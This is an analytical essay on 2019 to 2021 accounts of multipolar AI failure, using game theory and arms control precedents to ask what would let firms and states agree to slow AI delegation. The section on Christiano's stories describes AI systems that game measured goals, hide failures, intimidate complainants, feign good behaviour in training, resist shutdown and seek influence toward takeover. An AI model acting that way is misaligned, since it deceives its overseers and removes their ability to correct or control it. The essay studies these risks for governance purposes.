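# What the 2019 to 2021 accounts of multipolar AI failure assume about firms and states agreeing to slow down

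## The accounts, and what an agreement to slow down requires

Multipolar AI failure is a kind of scenario in which advanced AI leaves humanity extinct, or unable to steer its own future, although no single machine, company or government has seized control. "Multipolar" means that several firms, states or AI systems hold comparable power and none dominates. In the more familiar unipolar scenario, one powerful system surprises its makers and overwhelms everyone else. In multipolar scenarios, the harm builds up through competition, as each firm or state hands more decisions to machines because its rivals are doing so and it would lose ground if it stopped. Anyone who describes such a future therefore needs a view, stated or not, on why the competitors do not agree to slow down.

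Three accounts published between 2019 and 2021 differ on that point. In February 2019, Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* argued that AI can do harm through the incentives and environment that competitors share, even when nobody misuses it and no system malfunctions, and called this structural risk. A month later, Paul Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like* described how people first lose influence slowly to systems that pursue measurable goals and may then lose the rest suddenly to systems that seek power. In March 2021, Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* told several versions of a story in which automated companies trade with one another until people can no longer stop them. A RAAP is a process that tends toward the same outcome whichever agents carry out its steps.

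The first of these works is a policy essay that states directly what its authors think an agreement would take. Christiano and Critch wrote stories, and a writer can assume a failure in a story without predicting it. Christiano remarks that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be highly unlikely, and he offers his two parts as the most important problems "if we fail to solve intent alignment". Critch writes that he wants to describe the problems before the solutions, and that he believes the problems are tractable. So if no treaty appears in a story, its author may think treaties are impossible or unlikely, or may have left them out to keep the danger in view. Readers have to infer the author's assumption from the reasons given in the story. If a government in the story tries to hold back and fails, the author has given at least a sketch of an argument, but there may be no argument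 if nobody tries.

### Terms

Delegation means letting AI systems make decisions that people used to make, with less and less human checking. For example, a lender might at first have staff approve every loan its software recommends, later have them review only a sample, and eventually stop reviewing.

Christiano calls an AI system intent-aligned if it is trying to do what the person or institution it works for wants. Critch uses "single-single alignment" for the case of one system and one person or institution. Neither kind of alignment guarantees a good outcome for anyone else, because a system can faithfully serve an owner who is in ruinous competition with others.

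The alignment tax is the extra cost or lost performance of using an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists broadly similar burdens for a company that develops AI responsibly. The company spends money and time on testing, gives up some performance for safety (such as by limiting a self-driving car's speed), and loses revenue from products it decides not to build. It would bear many of these burdens even if it had no rivals.

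The competitive penalty is what a firm or state loses by restraining itself while its rivals do not. It can differ greatly in size from the tax. A month of extra testing may add little expense and still ruin a firm if whoever comes second gets almost nothing. Coordination capacity is the ability of competitors to reach, monitor and enforce an agreement that each of them prefers to unrestrained competition.

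### Two firms that must each decide whether to delegate

Suppose two firms, A and B, sell the same service, and each can keep human oversight of its AI systems or delegate. If both keep oversight, each earns 3. If one delegates alone, it works faster and more cheaply, takes most of the market and earns 5, while the other earns 0. If both delegate, neither has an advantage, both suffer from errors their staff used to catch, and each earns 1. In the table, Firm A's payoff comes first.

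| | Firm B keeps oversight | Firm B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A keeps oversight | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Firm A delegates | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps oversight, A earns 5 by delegating and 3 by keeping oversight. If B delegates, A earns 1 by delegating and 0 by keeping oversight. A does better by delegating in both cases, and so does B, so they earn 1 each when they could have earned 3 each by both keeping oversight. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and its result is a bargaining failure, meaning an outcome that every party thinks is worse than an available agreement they failed to reach. The competitive penalty is 1, the difference between keeping oversight and delegating when the rival delegates. The gain from cheating on a rival that keeps oversight is larger, at 2.

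The numbers are invented, and only their order makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. *Against Racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) includes the same caution about its own table of the race between states. Other numbers would change the exact thresholds below.

Firms meet more than once, and repetition can make restraint worthwhile. Suppose each firm follows a grim trigger strategy, keeping oversight as long as the other does and delegating forever after the first breach. Let *d* be the weight a firm gives to the next round relative to the present one. Permanent restraint is worth 3/(1 − *d*). Cheating is worth 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Restraint is at least as good when *d* is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5, the weight at which both plans are worth 6. The threat is credible because a firm that expects its rival to delegate does best by delegating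 too.

All this assumes that each firm notices the other's cheating after one round. If noticing takes two rounds, the cheater collects 5 twice, and the weight needed to sustain restraint rises to about 0.71. With four rounds it is about 0.84. If the rival never notices, no amount of patience is enough. The future also has to be open-ended. If both firms know which round is the last, neither has a reason to hold back in it, and the same then holds for each earlier round, back to the first.

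*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a paper from the American think tank RAND, stresses a related difficulty about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for people in most kinds of mental work. In its model, countries collect interim returns until AGI arrives, which happens once and ends the game. Repeated play supports restraint best when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round. A firm that expects AGI soon has few future rounds to weigh against the gain from cheating.

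### Adding a loss that falls on both

The table so far leaves out the harm that the three accounts are about, which would fall on everybody. So subtract a loss *L* from both firms whenever either of them delegates. Delegating alone now brings 5 − *L*, while mutual restraint still brings 3. Once *L* exceeds 2, a firm that expects its rival to hold back does best by holding back as well, even in a single round. With *L* = 3 the payoffs become:

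| | Firm B keeps oversight | Firm B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A keeps oversight | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |
| Firm A delegates | 2, −3 | −2, −2 |

If B holds back, A gets 2 by delegating and 3 by holding back too. If B delegates, A still does better by delegating, which yields −2, than by holding back, which yields −3. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, one where both delegate and one where both hold back, and both players prefer the second. Game theorists call this an assurance game or stag hunt. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) applies it to a race between states for superintelligent AI and calls it a trust dilemma. At least two heads of AI companies have described their preferences this way. In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that all his competitors would pause too, and he answered,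 "I think so" (quoted in *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, and added that an enforceable agreement is very hard to get.

Abraham and her colleagues derive the same switch between games from a slightly more detailed model. The country that reaches AGI first receives *A*, the other receives *B*, and both lose *c* if either accelerates. A country that holds back while its rival accelerates still has a chance *x*, below one half, of arriving first. Before subtracting *c*, a country gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) by accelerating against a restrained rival. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma if this gain exceeds *c* and an assurance game if *c* is larger. If *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25, the gain is 2, so the game changes at *c* = 2, the same threshold as for the two firms.

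Askell and her colleagues give the general rule that one side should cooperate if the expected value of doing so, given the chance that the other side cooperates, exceeds the expected value of defecting. In the first table, no degree of trust in its rival is enough to justify a firm's holding back. In the second, a firm should keep oversight if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. For other values of *L* above 2, that chance must exceed 1/(*L* − 1), which is 25% at *L* = 5. A larger shared loss therefore makes restraint easier to start, provided that neither firm has already concluded that the other won't hold back.

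That proviso explains an apparent contradiction in the recent literature. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the size of a shared catastrophe does not deter a race, because the loss appears in every player's payoff and cancels out. It does cancel in the right-hand column of the second table, where holding back is worse than delegating by 1 whatever the value of *L*. But Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will accelerate by default. A firm that is certain its rival will go ahead can ignore the left-hand column, where *L* does affect the choice. Tan's pessimistic conclusion depends on that certainty, which is an assumption that the mathematics cannot establish.

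The table also assumes that a single firm that delegates causes the whole loss, so the other gains no safety by holding back. If the loss were instead greater when both delegate than when one does, by more than 1, restraint would be the best reply even to delegation. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds something similar in a more elaborate model, where the danger depends on how far the most advanced firm has run ahead of safety research. When the risk is low, racing is the only stable pattern. In a middle range, racing and restraint are both stable. When the risk is high enough, unrestrained racing is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

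### Five questions for each account

Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that international norms need a sufficiently common definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw lines, technical means to monitor whether parties stay within them, and political means to punish violations credibly. Askell and her colleagues name five conditions that favour cooperation: trust, a large gain from mutual restraint, little harm to a party that restrains itself alone, little advantage for a party that cheats, and a large loss if all sides cheat. Both lists overlap with the factors the game reveals, though neither has a separate entry for the number of parties or for timing. Five questions cover all these factors.

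1. Do the parties see *L*? What moves a firm is the loss it believes in. If A puts *L* at 3 and B puts it at 1, B will delegate whatever A does, and A, knowing this, will delegate too. One sceptic is enough. The belief need not be extreme, however. By the arithmetic in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a forum post by a philosophy teacher, a 10% chance of catastrophe is the tipping point for someone who thinks catastrophe nine times as bad as victory is good.

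2. How large is the competitive penalty? In an assurance game it does not decide whether restraint can be stable, but it does decide how much trust restraint needs. Take the second table and let the firm that holds back alone lose a further 4. The penalty is now 5 instead of 1, and the firm must think its rival's restraint more than 83% likely, where 50% was enough before. A writer who assumes that whoever brakes is finished has assumed that nearly perfect trust is necessary.

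3. Can they check and punish? Askell and her colleagues point out that a vague agreement leaves no bright line between keeping it and breaking it. Delegation is awkward in this respect, since an outsider may be able to confirm that a manager signs every decision without learning whether the manager reads any. Secrecy adds to the problem. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let rivals see a new model only when its maker deploys it. In the middle range of risk, restraint then survives only if the delay is short enough, because a long one lets the cheater build a lasting lead before anyone responds.

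4. How many must agree? If any one of several rivals can bring on the loss, a firm has to trust all of them at once. To be 50% sure of five rivals who decide independently, it must be about 87% sure of each, and with ten rivals about 93%. The count also depends on who can bind whom. Abraham and her colleagues have only two players because they assume that governments set the pace for the companies in their countries. An author who doubts that assumption faces a much longer list of signatories.

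5. Does recognition come before the point of no return, the moment after which people could no longer reverse delegation even if they all agreed to? Until the parties recognise *L* they behave as in the first table, and every round of delegation may make the next harder to undo. A warning shot, meaning a harmful but survivable AI failure that is clear enough to prompt a response, could move them to the second table in time. If it comes too late, keeping oversight is no longer among their options, and the answers to the other four questions stop mattering.

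## 2019: Governance researchers treat agreement as hard but possible

Zwetsloot and Dafoe, who both had ties to Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI when they wrote their essay, objected to the way policy analysts usually sorted the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents. They argued that this sorting directs attention to the last step before the harm. The remedy for misuse is then to punish or exclude the person responsible, and the remedy for a malfunction is a more careful engineer. In both cases the analyst looks for one agent whose different behaviour would have prevented the harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume that in many situations no such agent exists, because the risk would stay about the same whichever agent changed its behaviour. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

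Their historical example is the European railway system of 1914. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them, but interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent reading, which historians still debate, this helped turn largely defensive decisions into a general war.

In a later forum post, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Whittlestone and a co-author explain that changing one actor does so little because many people could set off the avalanche, and preventing it would mean stopping all of them. But this holds only for some kinds of rivalry. In the two-firm game with a shared loss, Firm A cannot prevent the loss by holding back if Firm B has already decided to delegate. If B would hold back for as long as A does, A's choice determines the outcome. Zwetsloot and Dafoe write of "many situations" and offer no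 way to tell which kind of rivalry AI presents.

If no actor can lower the risk alone, several have to change together, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe conclude that coordinated change is often the most effective policy and sometimes the only one. This step has a gap, because engineers could in principle lower the risk without anybody's agreement by finding a safe design that is as fast and capable as an unsafe one. With no alignment tax to avoid, firms would have little reason to choose the less safe design. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say only that technical work alone is not sufficient, and they do not ask how much of the problem it could remove.

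### A disabled brake and a conditional promise

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example from industry is a self-driving Uber car that hit and killed a pedestrian in early 2018. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system. By Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account, investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' vehicles, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the self-driving unit.

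The case shows how career and market pressure can produce what looks like a technical fault. It is weaker support for the claim about single agents, since one team could have prevented this crash by leaving the brake on. The claim applies better to the next crash, because other engineers working for the same chief executive against the same competitors might well have made the same choice. A commenter under Whittlestone and her co-author's post objected to calling the crash just an accident, because the engineers had probably realised they were making the car less safe. Lawyers would ask whether that was reckless, which also matters for policy because the threat of a lawsuit is one of the pressures a government can add.

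For states, Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense. Work said that the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and it found itself at a disadvantage because they were "operating at machine speed". Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the remark to show that officials who know the accident risk may still feel compelled to accept it. But Work's condition also means that a state with these preferences holds back as long as its rivals do, as players in an assurance game do when they trust each other. If officials in rival states think the same way, no state has to be the first to pursue these weapons.

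Each side would still need to know that the other had not started deploying autonomous weapons, and an observer may be unable to tell whether a person approves a drone's targets or its software picks them. Askell and colleagues report that some parties have given this difficulty as their reason for refusing strict rules on such weapons. A side that only suspected the other of deploying them could then respond as if it had.

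### Regulators at home and rivals abroad

Zwetsloot and Dafoe see a familiar remedy within a country, where legislatures, agencies and courts can set rules and liabilities that every firm knows about and accepts, even if grudgingly. They write that the biggest obstacle in practice tends to be regulators' lack of resources and competence. States that want to restrain one another also need a competent regulator, but they have no legitimate authority above them to put its rules into effect.

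The two-firm game shows how much such an authority is worth. Without a shared loss, a firm earned 5 by delegating alone and 3 when both firms kept oversight. Suppose a regulator imposes a fine of 2.5 on any firm that delegates. Delegating alone then earns 2.5, less than the 3 each firm earns when both keep oversight. Delegating alongside a rival earns −1.5, less than the 0 from keeping oversight alone. Each firm does best by keeping oversight whatever its rival does, so neither needs to trust the other. Two states in the same position have nobody to impose the fine, and must rely on trust or on their own power to retaliate.

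Askell and colleagues give drug companies as a real example of this effect. These companies also gain by reaching the market early, yet they do not compete by abandoning safety. The researchers think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers already make companies in established industries bear more of the cost of their failures.

The same paper gives reasons to doubt that national regulators could do this for AI. A regulator cannot easily judge a risk that the developers themselves do not know how to measure, and a larger budget may not help if nobody has the necessary knowledge. Because a company cannot pay damages beyond its means, it has too little reason to avoid the very worst outcomes. AI companies can also move abroad fairly easily, so strict rules in one country may lead governments to compete for them, although the authors note that such competition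 can also raise standards. To that extent, solving the easier problem of domestic regulation depends on solving the harder one of international coordination.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe say international norms need four things: a shared definition of the problem, agreed lines, means to monitor them, and means to punish those who cross them. They add that even these do not guarantee success. In a single sentence, they cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol as evidence that rivals have sometimes succeeded despite tensions, "at least for a while", but they do not check either example against their four conditions.

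### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

In May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted American and Soviet defences against ballistic missiles. If one superpower could shoot down most of the missiles fired at it in retaliation, it might be tempted to strike first, and the other would build more missiles to get through. The preamble states the shared premise that limiting defences would help to curb the race in offensive weapons and make nuclear war less likely.

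Historians complicate what looks like a shared definition of the problem. According to Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, people have wanted arms control in order to move towards disarmament, to make a first strike less tempting, or to gain an advantage over an adversary. Maurer argues that the treaty's supporters managed to serve all three purposes, and that successful agreements have generally combined purposes because there was no consensus on a single one. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, adds that Washington and Moscow also used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance of world politics. If these accounts are right, Zwetsloot and Dafoe's demand for a common definition is stricter than it needs to be, because the parties had to agree on what to limit but could keep their separate reasons for limiting it. Cameron's point also suggests that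 two leading AI powers might share a motive for agreement that everyone behind them would resent.

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty barred the United States and the Soviet Union from building missile defences that covered their whole territory. Each could have two sites, each with a radius of 150 kilometres and at most 100 launchers and 100 interceptor missiles, and a 1974 protocol cut the allowance to one site. The treaty banned even the testing of defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land launchers. Because a large radar can track satellites or guide interceptors, early-warning radars had to stand at the edge of the country and face outward. According to the State Department's analysis, the treaty did not limit air defence or space tracking as long as neither side tested or converted such systems for use against missiles.

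The parties monitored one another through what the ABM Treaty calls national technical means, chiefly satellites. Each promised not to interfere with the other's and not to conceal things deliberately. The treaty included almost no formal punishment. It set up a Standing Consultative Commission to discuss doubts about compliance, but the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017), an American policy organisation, notes that the commission could not impose sanctions. Each side was protected mainly by its ability to build defences or more missiles if the other cheated. This threat resembles the grim trigger of the two-firm game, and it requires no court, provided each party can see a breach in time to respond.

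The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted thirty years, and the United States did not cite Russian cheating as its reason for leaving. In *Remarks Announcing the United States Withdrawal From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, Bush (2001) said that the treaty hindered the development of protection against terrorist and "rogue state" missile attacks. The formal note to Russia, as the Arms Control Association reported, referred to countries and non-state groups seeking weapons of mass destruction. The treaty allowed either party to leave on six months' notice. In June 2002, in his *Statement on Formal Withdrawal From the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, Bush (2002) said that the Cold War world it was designed for was gone. The treaty became unattractive to the United States once it worried more about outsiders who had never signed. A pact between two leading AI developers would be vulnerable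 to the same problem as soon as a third came close to catching up.

An agreement on AI would lack much of what made the treaty workable. The treaty had two parties, and the things it limited were large, fixed and visible from space. Restraint also saved both governments money, because a missile defence is expensive and earns nothing. By contrast, a firm that keeps people in charge of its decisions gives up revenue for as long as it does so.

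### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, chiefly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 chemists had proposed that CFCs could damage the layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation, and in 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments therefore shared an account of the danger when the first countries signed, although researchers had not yet settled the cause of the Antarctic loss. This is mildly encouraging for AI, since it suggests that governments can agree on what a danger is before the science is certain.

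The limits were easy to define. The negotiators listed particular chemicals and set cuts as percentages of each country's 1986 consumption, and later amendments turned the cuts into a phase-out. Countries report what they produce, import and export, and anyone with the right instruments can check the total, because the gases mix into the open air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had risen again. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

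The protocol also penalised countries that stayed out. Members had to stop buying the listed chemicals from non-members, so a country that hoped to profit from everyone else's restraint would lose much of its market. Poorer countries received ten extra years to comply and, after 1990, money from a common fund. These terms changed the payoffs by making it less profitable to stay out and less expensive to join.

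The payoffs favoured cutting CFCs. Chemical companies could develop substitutes at a tolerable cost, and an American government analysis of the period estimated that the United States would gain from cutting CFCs even if no other country did. On that estimate, the largest economy did not face a prisoner's dilemma, since restraint was its best choice whatever the others chose. AI would be similar if companies could buy, at a tolerable price, an aligned system that performed as well as an unaligned one. Keeping human oversight is different, because firms want the speed and savings that come from removing it. Unlike CFC emissions, the removal of oversight also leaves no trace in the air that outsiders can measure.

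### Inspections that reveal too much to a rival

Satellites and air samples let the parties to these two treaties check on one another without entering anything secret. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, a paper that does not discuss AI, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the ability to check without exposing secrets is close to decisive for arms control. They argue that states refuse inspections because an inspector who can confirm that a base has no banned weapon may also learn how to attack the base. Many theorists instead explain the rarity of arms control by the fear of secret cheating, but Coe and Vaynman reply that a state could always remove that fear by opening its territory to inspectors.

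In their model one state may arm in secret while another watches. An agreement survives if the first state expects to lose at least as much from cheating as it would gain, which happens when

*d*[*q* + *m*(1 − *q*)]*S* ≥ *dqG* − *k*.

As before, *d* is the weight given to the next round. *q* is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds within a round, and *m* is the chance that monitoring detects an attempt. *S* is the surplus the agreement creates, which a cheater loses if caught. *G* is how much more a cheater gets by succeeding than by being caught, and *k* is the cost of trying.

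Rivals have to accept closer monitoring when they can get ahead more quickly. For example, suppose *d* is 0.99, *S* is 10, *G* is 40 and *k* is 1. If an attempt to get ahead has a 10% chance of success in each round, monitoring must catch it about 22% of the time. If the chance of success is 20%, the required rate rises to about 62%.

Openness also has an upper limit, beyond which the watching state learns so much that it would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. A deal is possible only if this limit is above the minimum openness that the inequality requires. Coe and Vaynman prove as a corollary that if monitoring revealed nothing useful except compliance, a deal would always be possible, even if the temptation to cheat were strong and neither side trusted the other.

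The researchers test their argument on three sets of negotiations, over arms races that account for almost 40% of all military spending in the past two centuries. After the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq obstructed inspections even though it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. The security office that hid those programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, so inspectors could not investigate the concealment without also learning how he was protected. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which take years to build and which spies could count. They reached no agreement on aircraft, partly because factories could switch from civilian to military models. Inspectors could have checked the factories, but Britain feared that visits would expose how poorly armed it was.

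The third set shows that narrower inspections can make agreement possible. In the early 1980s, American negotiators proposed inspecting any Soviet missile site at any time, then realised that they could not accept such visits at home. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles used a narrower method. At one Soviet factory, a sensor checked whether missiles leaving the gate were of the banned type, without revealing technical details of the permitted ones.

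By these criteria, AI is closer to aircraft than to battleships. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be more intrusive when a capability is small, quick to deploy, spread over many sites or hard to tell from civilian equipment, and they name cyber weapons as harder to limit than warships. Delegating decisions to AI has all of these features. To confirm that people still review an AI system's decisions, an inspector might need access to the software, the records it handles and the staff who use it, all of which would be valuable to a competitor. Coe and Vaynman mention some things that help, including a neutral inspector who reports only whether a party complies, and better remote sensing. An equivalent of the factory sensor that confirmed one fact about an AI system and hid the rest would answer their objection.

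### What changes the calculation for firms

Askell and colleagues take up the same problem for companies. All three authors were at OpenAI, which was itself in the race they describe. They use "cooperation" to mean keeping up an acceptable level of investment in safety, security and the study of social effects, on the understanding that others do the same. A firm can do this and still compete as hard as it likes on research. Such an agreement sets a minimum standard for safety, and it slows the race only to the extent that meeting the standard takes time.

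The effect of their five factors can be worked out with the two-firm game in which delegation by either firm lowers both firms' payoffs by 3. If a firm thinks its rival will keep oversight with probability *p*, it expects 3*p* − 3(1 − *p*) from keeping oversight and 2*p* − 2(1 − *p*) from delegating. Keeping oversight is better when *p* is above 50%, the threshold found earlier. The table changes one payoff at a time by half a point.

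| Factor | What changes | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | The firm's estimate of *p* rises | 50%, but the firm is more likely to reach it |
| Shared upside | Mutual restraint pays 3.5 instead of 3 | 40% |
| Low exposure | Restraint alone pays −2.5 instead of −3 | 33% |
| Low advantage | Delegating alone pays 1.5 instead of 2 | 40% |
| Shared downside | Mutual delegation pays −2.5 instead of −2 | 33% |

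In the harsher game without a shared loss, where delegating alone yields 5 and mutual restraint yields 3, most of these changes would achieve nothing by themselves. Trust begins to matter only if the reward for mutual restraint rises, or the reward for cheating falls, by more than 2 in total.

The risk of a catastrophe that any one firm could cause helps firms agree only by making it less attractive to cheat on a restrained rival, a factor the authors call low advantage. The risk would seem to belong under shared downside, but when the rival is certain to delegate, a firm faces the same loss whether or not it delegates too, as in Tan's argument.

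Askell and colleagues recommend four strategies: correcting false beliefs about the risks and about rivals' interests, collaborating on research, opening development to outside scrutiny, and rewarding high standards. They suggest that firms become more open in small steps, so that a firm has less to gain from cheating at any one step. One possible reward they mention is early access to the newest computing hardware. This would work somewhat like the ozone treaty's trade rules, because a firm outside the arrangement would lose something it needs.

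They also cite OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project that came close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. A firm that believed this promise would have less to fear from falling behind. But OpenAI would judge which projects qualified, so the promise lacks the clear line that Zwetsloot and Dafoe require.

Self-regulation in other industries suggests that promises work better when someone can enforce them. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear operators inspect one another's plants, has a better reputation than Responsible Care, a similar scheme in the chemical industry. Askell and her colleagues suggest that this may be because the nuclear industry has a government regulator that can monitor the institute's programme and impose meaningful sanctions. If so, firms may cooperate best where a state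 can already enforce their commitments, and governments would still have to solve the problem of restraining firms in different countries.

The authors acknowledge that they simplify by treating cooperation as all or nothing and assuming that each firm understands what the other is doing. They also assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, but they cite research which finds that latecomers often do better, so they present their analysis as a study of the more pessimistic scenarios. They think the analysis is too pessimistic in one respect, because it leaves out repeated interaction between firms, although very rapid progress would make the race more like a single round.

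Another limit, more important for the multipolar stories, is that the paper is about companies that develop AI, of which only a few lead at any time. Banks, manufacturers and government offices also delegate decisions to AI, and a safety agreement among developers would not by itself stop them from dismissing the people who check those decisions.

### What the case for possibility leaves open

Zwetsloot and Dafoe end by saying that cooperation becomes possible when leaders realise that structural risks are collective and that all sides can gain by addressing them. This recognition is necessary, but the interwar negotiations suggest that it is not enough. Britain and France both took part in talks to limit their arms, yet could not agree on who could inspect whose factories.

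Neither the essay nor the paper by Askell and her colleagues estimates the chance of success. The two treaties show that rivals can sometimes restrain a technology, but not how often, because the authors picked them as successes. Coe and Vaynman describe arms control as exceedingly rare. Askell and her colleagues also regard it as an open question whether competition in AI will produce a collective action problem at all, and how severe one would be.

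Zwetsloot and Dafoe also give no reason to think that AI resembles missile defence or refrigerants in the respects that made those agreements possible. Some of their own material suggests that it does not. They note that AI might help a state find an enemy's hidden missiles and submarines, which would weaken the assurance of retaliation on which the ABM Treaty rested.

The researchers also set no deadline. They urge governments to start while matters are relatively calm, so that nobody has to invent a way of deliberating in the middle of a crisis, but they do not ask how long an agreement takes or how much time AI development will leave for one. The precedents were slow. The Montreal Protocol came thirteen years after the first warning about CFCs. The superpowers failed to agree on a freeze of their nuclear forces in 1964 and signed the ABM Treaty eight years later, after satellites had made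 checking possible. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles took seven years from the start of talks. If delegation became irreversible within five years of the first serious proposal to limit it, an agreement as slow as any of these would come too late.

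## March 2019: Christiano's stories assume that people cannot see the danger clearly or afford to act on it

Zwetsloot and Dafoe hoped that leaders would recognise a shared danger and then cooperate. In *What Failure Looks Like*, posted a month later, Paul Christiano describes two ways this could go wrong. In Part I people never properly recognise the danger, and in Part II they recognise it but would have to give up too much to act on it. Both parts assume that nobody has solved intent alignment, which Christiano was then researching at OpenAI, and that companies and governments have nevertheless put AI systems to work throughout the economy.

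### Part I: the figures improve while people lose control

Some goals are much easier to measure than others. A police force can count reported crimes, but it can't easily tell how much crime it has prevented. Machine learning tries many possibilities and keeps those that score well, so it is good at pursuing whatever people can measure. Christiano expects institutions to hand more and more work to such systems, and the measures to become less reliable guides to what people wanted. An automated police force might reduce complaints by hiding its failures and intimidating the people who complain.

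For a while people can correct this by choosing a better measure when one goes wrong, or by banning a particular abuse. Later the economy becomes too complicated for them to work out the corrections, so they use AI systems for that as well. These systems have the same fault as the ones they supervise, because they also pursue something measurable, such as the number of abuses that auditors detect. Eventually the AI systems oppose any large reform because it would lower their scores.

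The failure Christiano describes can happen without anyone refusing to cooperate. He writes that there may be no single moment when people agree that things have gone wrong. Many voters sense a problem, but most of the reforms they push for are badly aimed. Experts disagree in good faith, because people really are getting richer for a time and AI's growing influence looks much like ordinary corporate lobbying. An expert could reasonably ask whether an AI system's purposes are any worse than those of the shareholders or corrupt officials who would otherwise be in charge.

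In the two-firm game, this amounts to a disagreement about the shared loss *L*. A government that sees rising incomes and falling crime figures will estimate *L* to be near zero and so have no reason to negotiate. Even a worried government would struggle to say what a treaty should limit.

### Part II: people know about the danger but not its size

The second part concerns AI systems that seek influence for themselves. Training could produce them by accident, because a system that seeks influence would perform well in training in order to gain it, and so would look the same as one that just does its job. Christiano does not know how often this would happen but finds it very plausible that it would happen by default. Stricter tests may not help, since they also reward systems for learning to pass them.

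At first these systems gain influence by being useful. Now and then one fails badly: an automated company runs off with the money, or a law enforcement system seizes resources and resists when officials try to shut it down. Christiano expects such incidents to make the danger generally understood. But people still cannot tell how large the risk to society as a whole is, and reducing it may be expensive if engineers have no good technical solution. He concludes that people may not manage to respond until they get a clear warning shot.

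Meanwhile, society comes to depend on so many automated systems that it could not recover if many failed together, which is the point of no return in this part of the story. Influence-seeking systems then have less reason to behave, because they can expect to keep influence after a collapse. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack causes the first failures, which set off others. To prevent this, people would have had to reduce their dependence on the machines beforehand, through a large, deliberate effort that Christiano thinks might be very expensive.

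### How fixing small failures can remove the warning

Christiano adds that if people are good at stopping small failures early, they may never see a medium-sized one. Good engineering could therefore leave society less prepared for a large failure.

To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose AI systems cause 100 small failures a year, and 1% of these escape their operators and grow serious enough to alarm a government. The chance of at least one such warning within five years is about 99%. If better operators let only 0.1% escape, each year is safer, but the chance of a warning falls to about 39%. In that case, if society passes the point of no return at the end of the five years, it will probably have had no such warning.

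The argument also depends on the premise that whatever stops the small failures does little to prevent the large one. If operators were repairing the underlying fault, fewer warnings would mean less danger. Christiano's account of training gives a reason to doubt that they are, because correcting a system that has misbehaved may only teach it to wait for a better opportunity. Good operators also make the machines look reliable, which encourages everyone to depend on them more.

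Two commenters under the post gave reasons to expect more warnings than this. Donald Hobson argued that systems which learn by trial and error would have to cause several public outcries before learning to avoid them, and that the resulting mistrust would slow adoption. niplav pointed out that influence-seeking systems gain by acting before their rivals do, so some would act too early, and people would be more likely to respond. Neither commenter shows that governments would draw the right lesson.

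Clarke (2020) explains in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* that how fast the harm builds also matters. People ignore the warnings when it builds slowly, as with climate change, but when it builds very fast, the first warning may already be the disaster. Clarke leans towards thinking that faster is worse, because institutions move slowly even after a shock, and suggests that researchers describe in advance what early warnings would look like. Governments could then also learn from small failures that operators caught, instead of waiting for one that operators missed.

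### One sentence about states that brake

The two parts rely on different obstacles to restraint.

| Obstacle | Part I | Part II |
|---|---|---|
| People do not share an understanding of the danger | The main obstacle | People know the danger exists but cannot judge its size |
| A state that restrains itself quickly falls behind | Asserted in one sentence | Not mentioned |
| Reducing the danger is expensive | Implied by the wealth that AI brings | Stated, unless engineers find a good technical solution |
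| Recognition comes too late | There may be no clear moment of recognition | The warning may not come before the point of no return |

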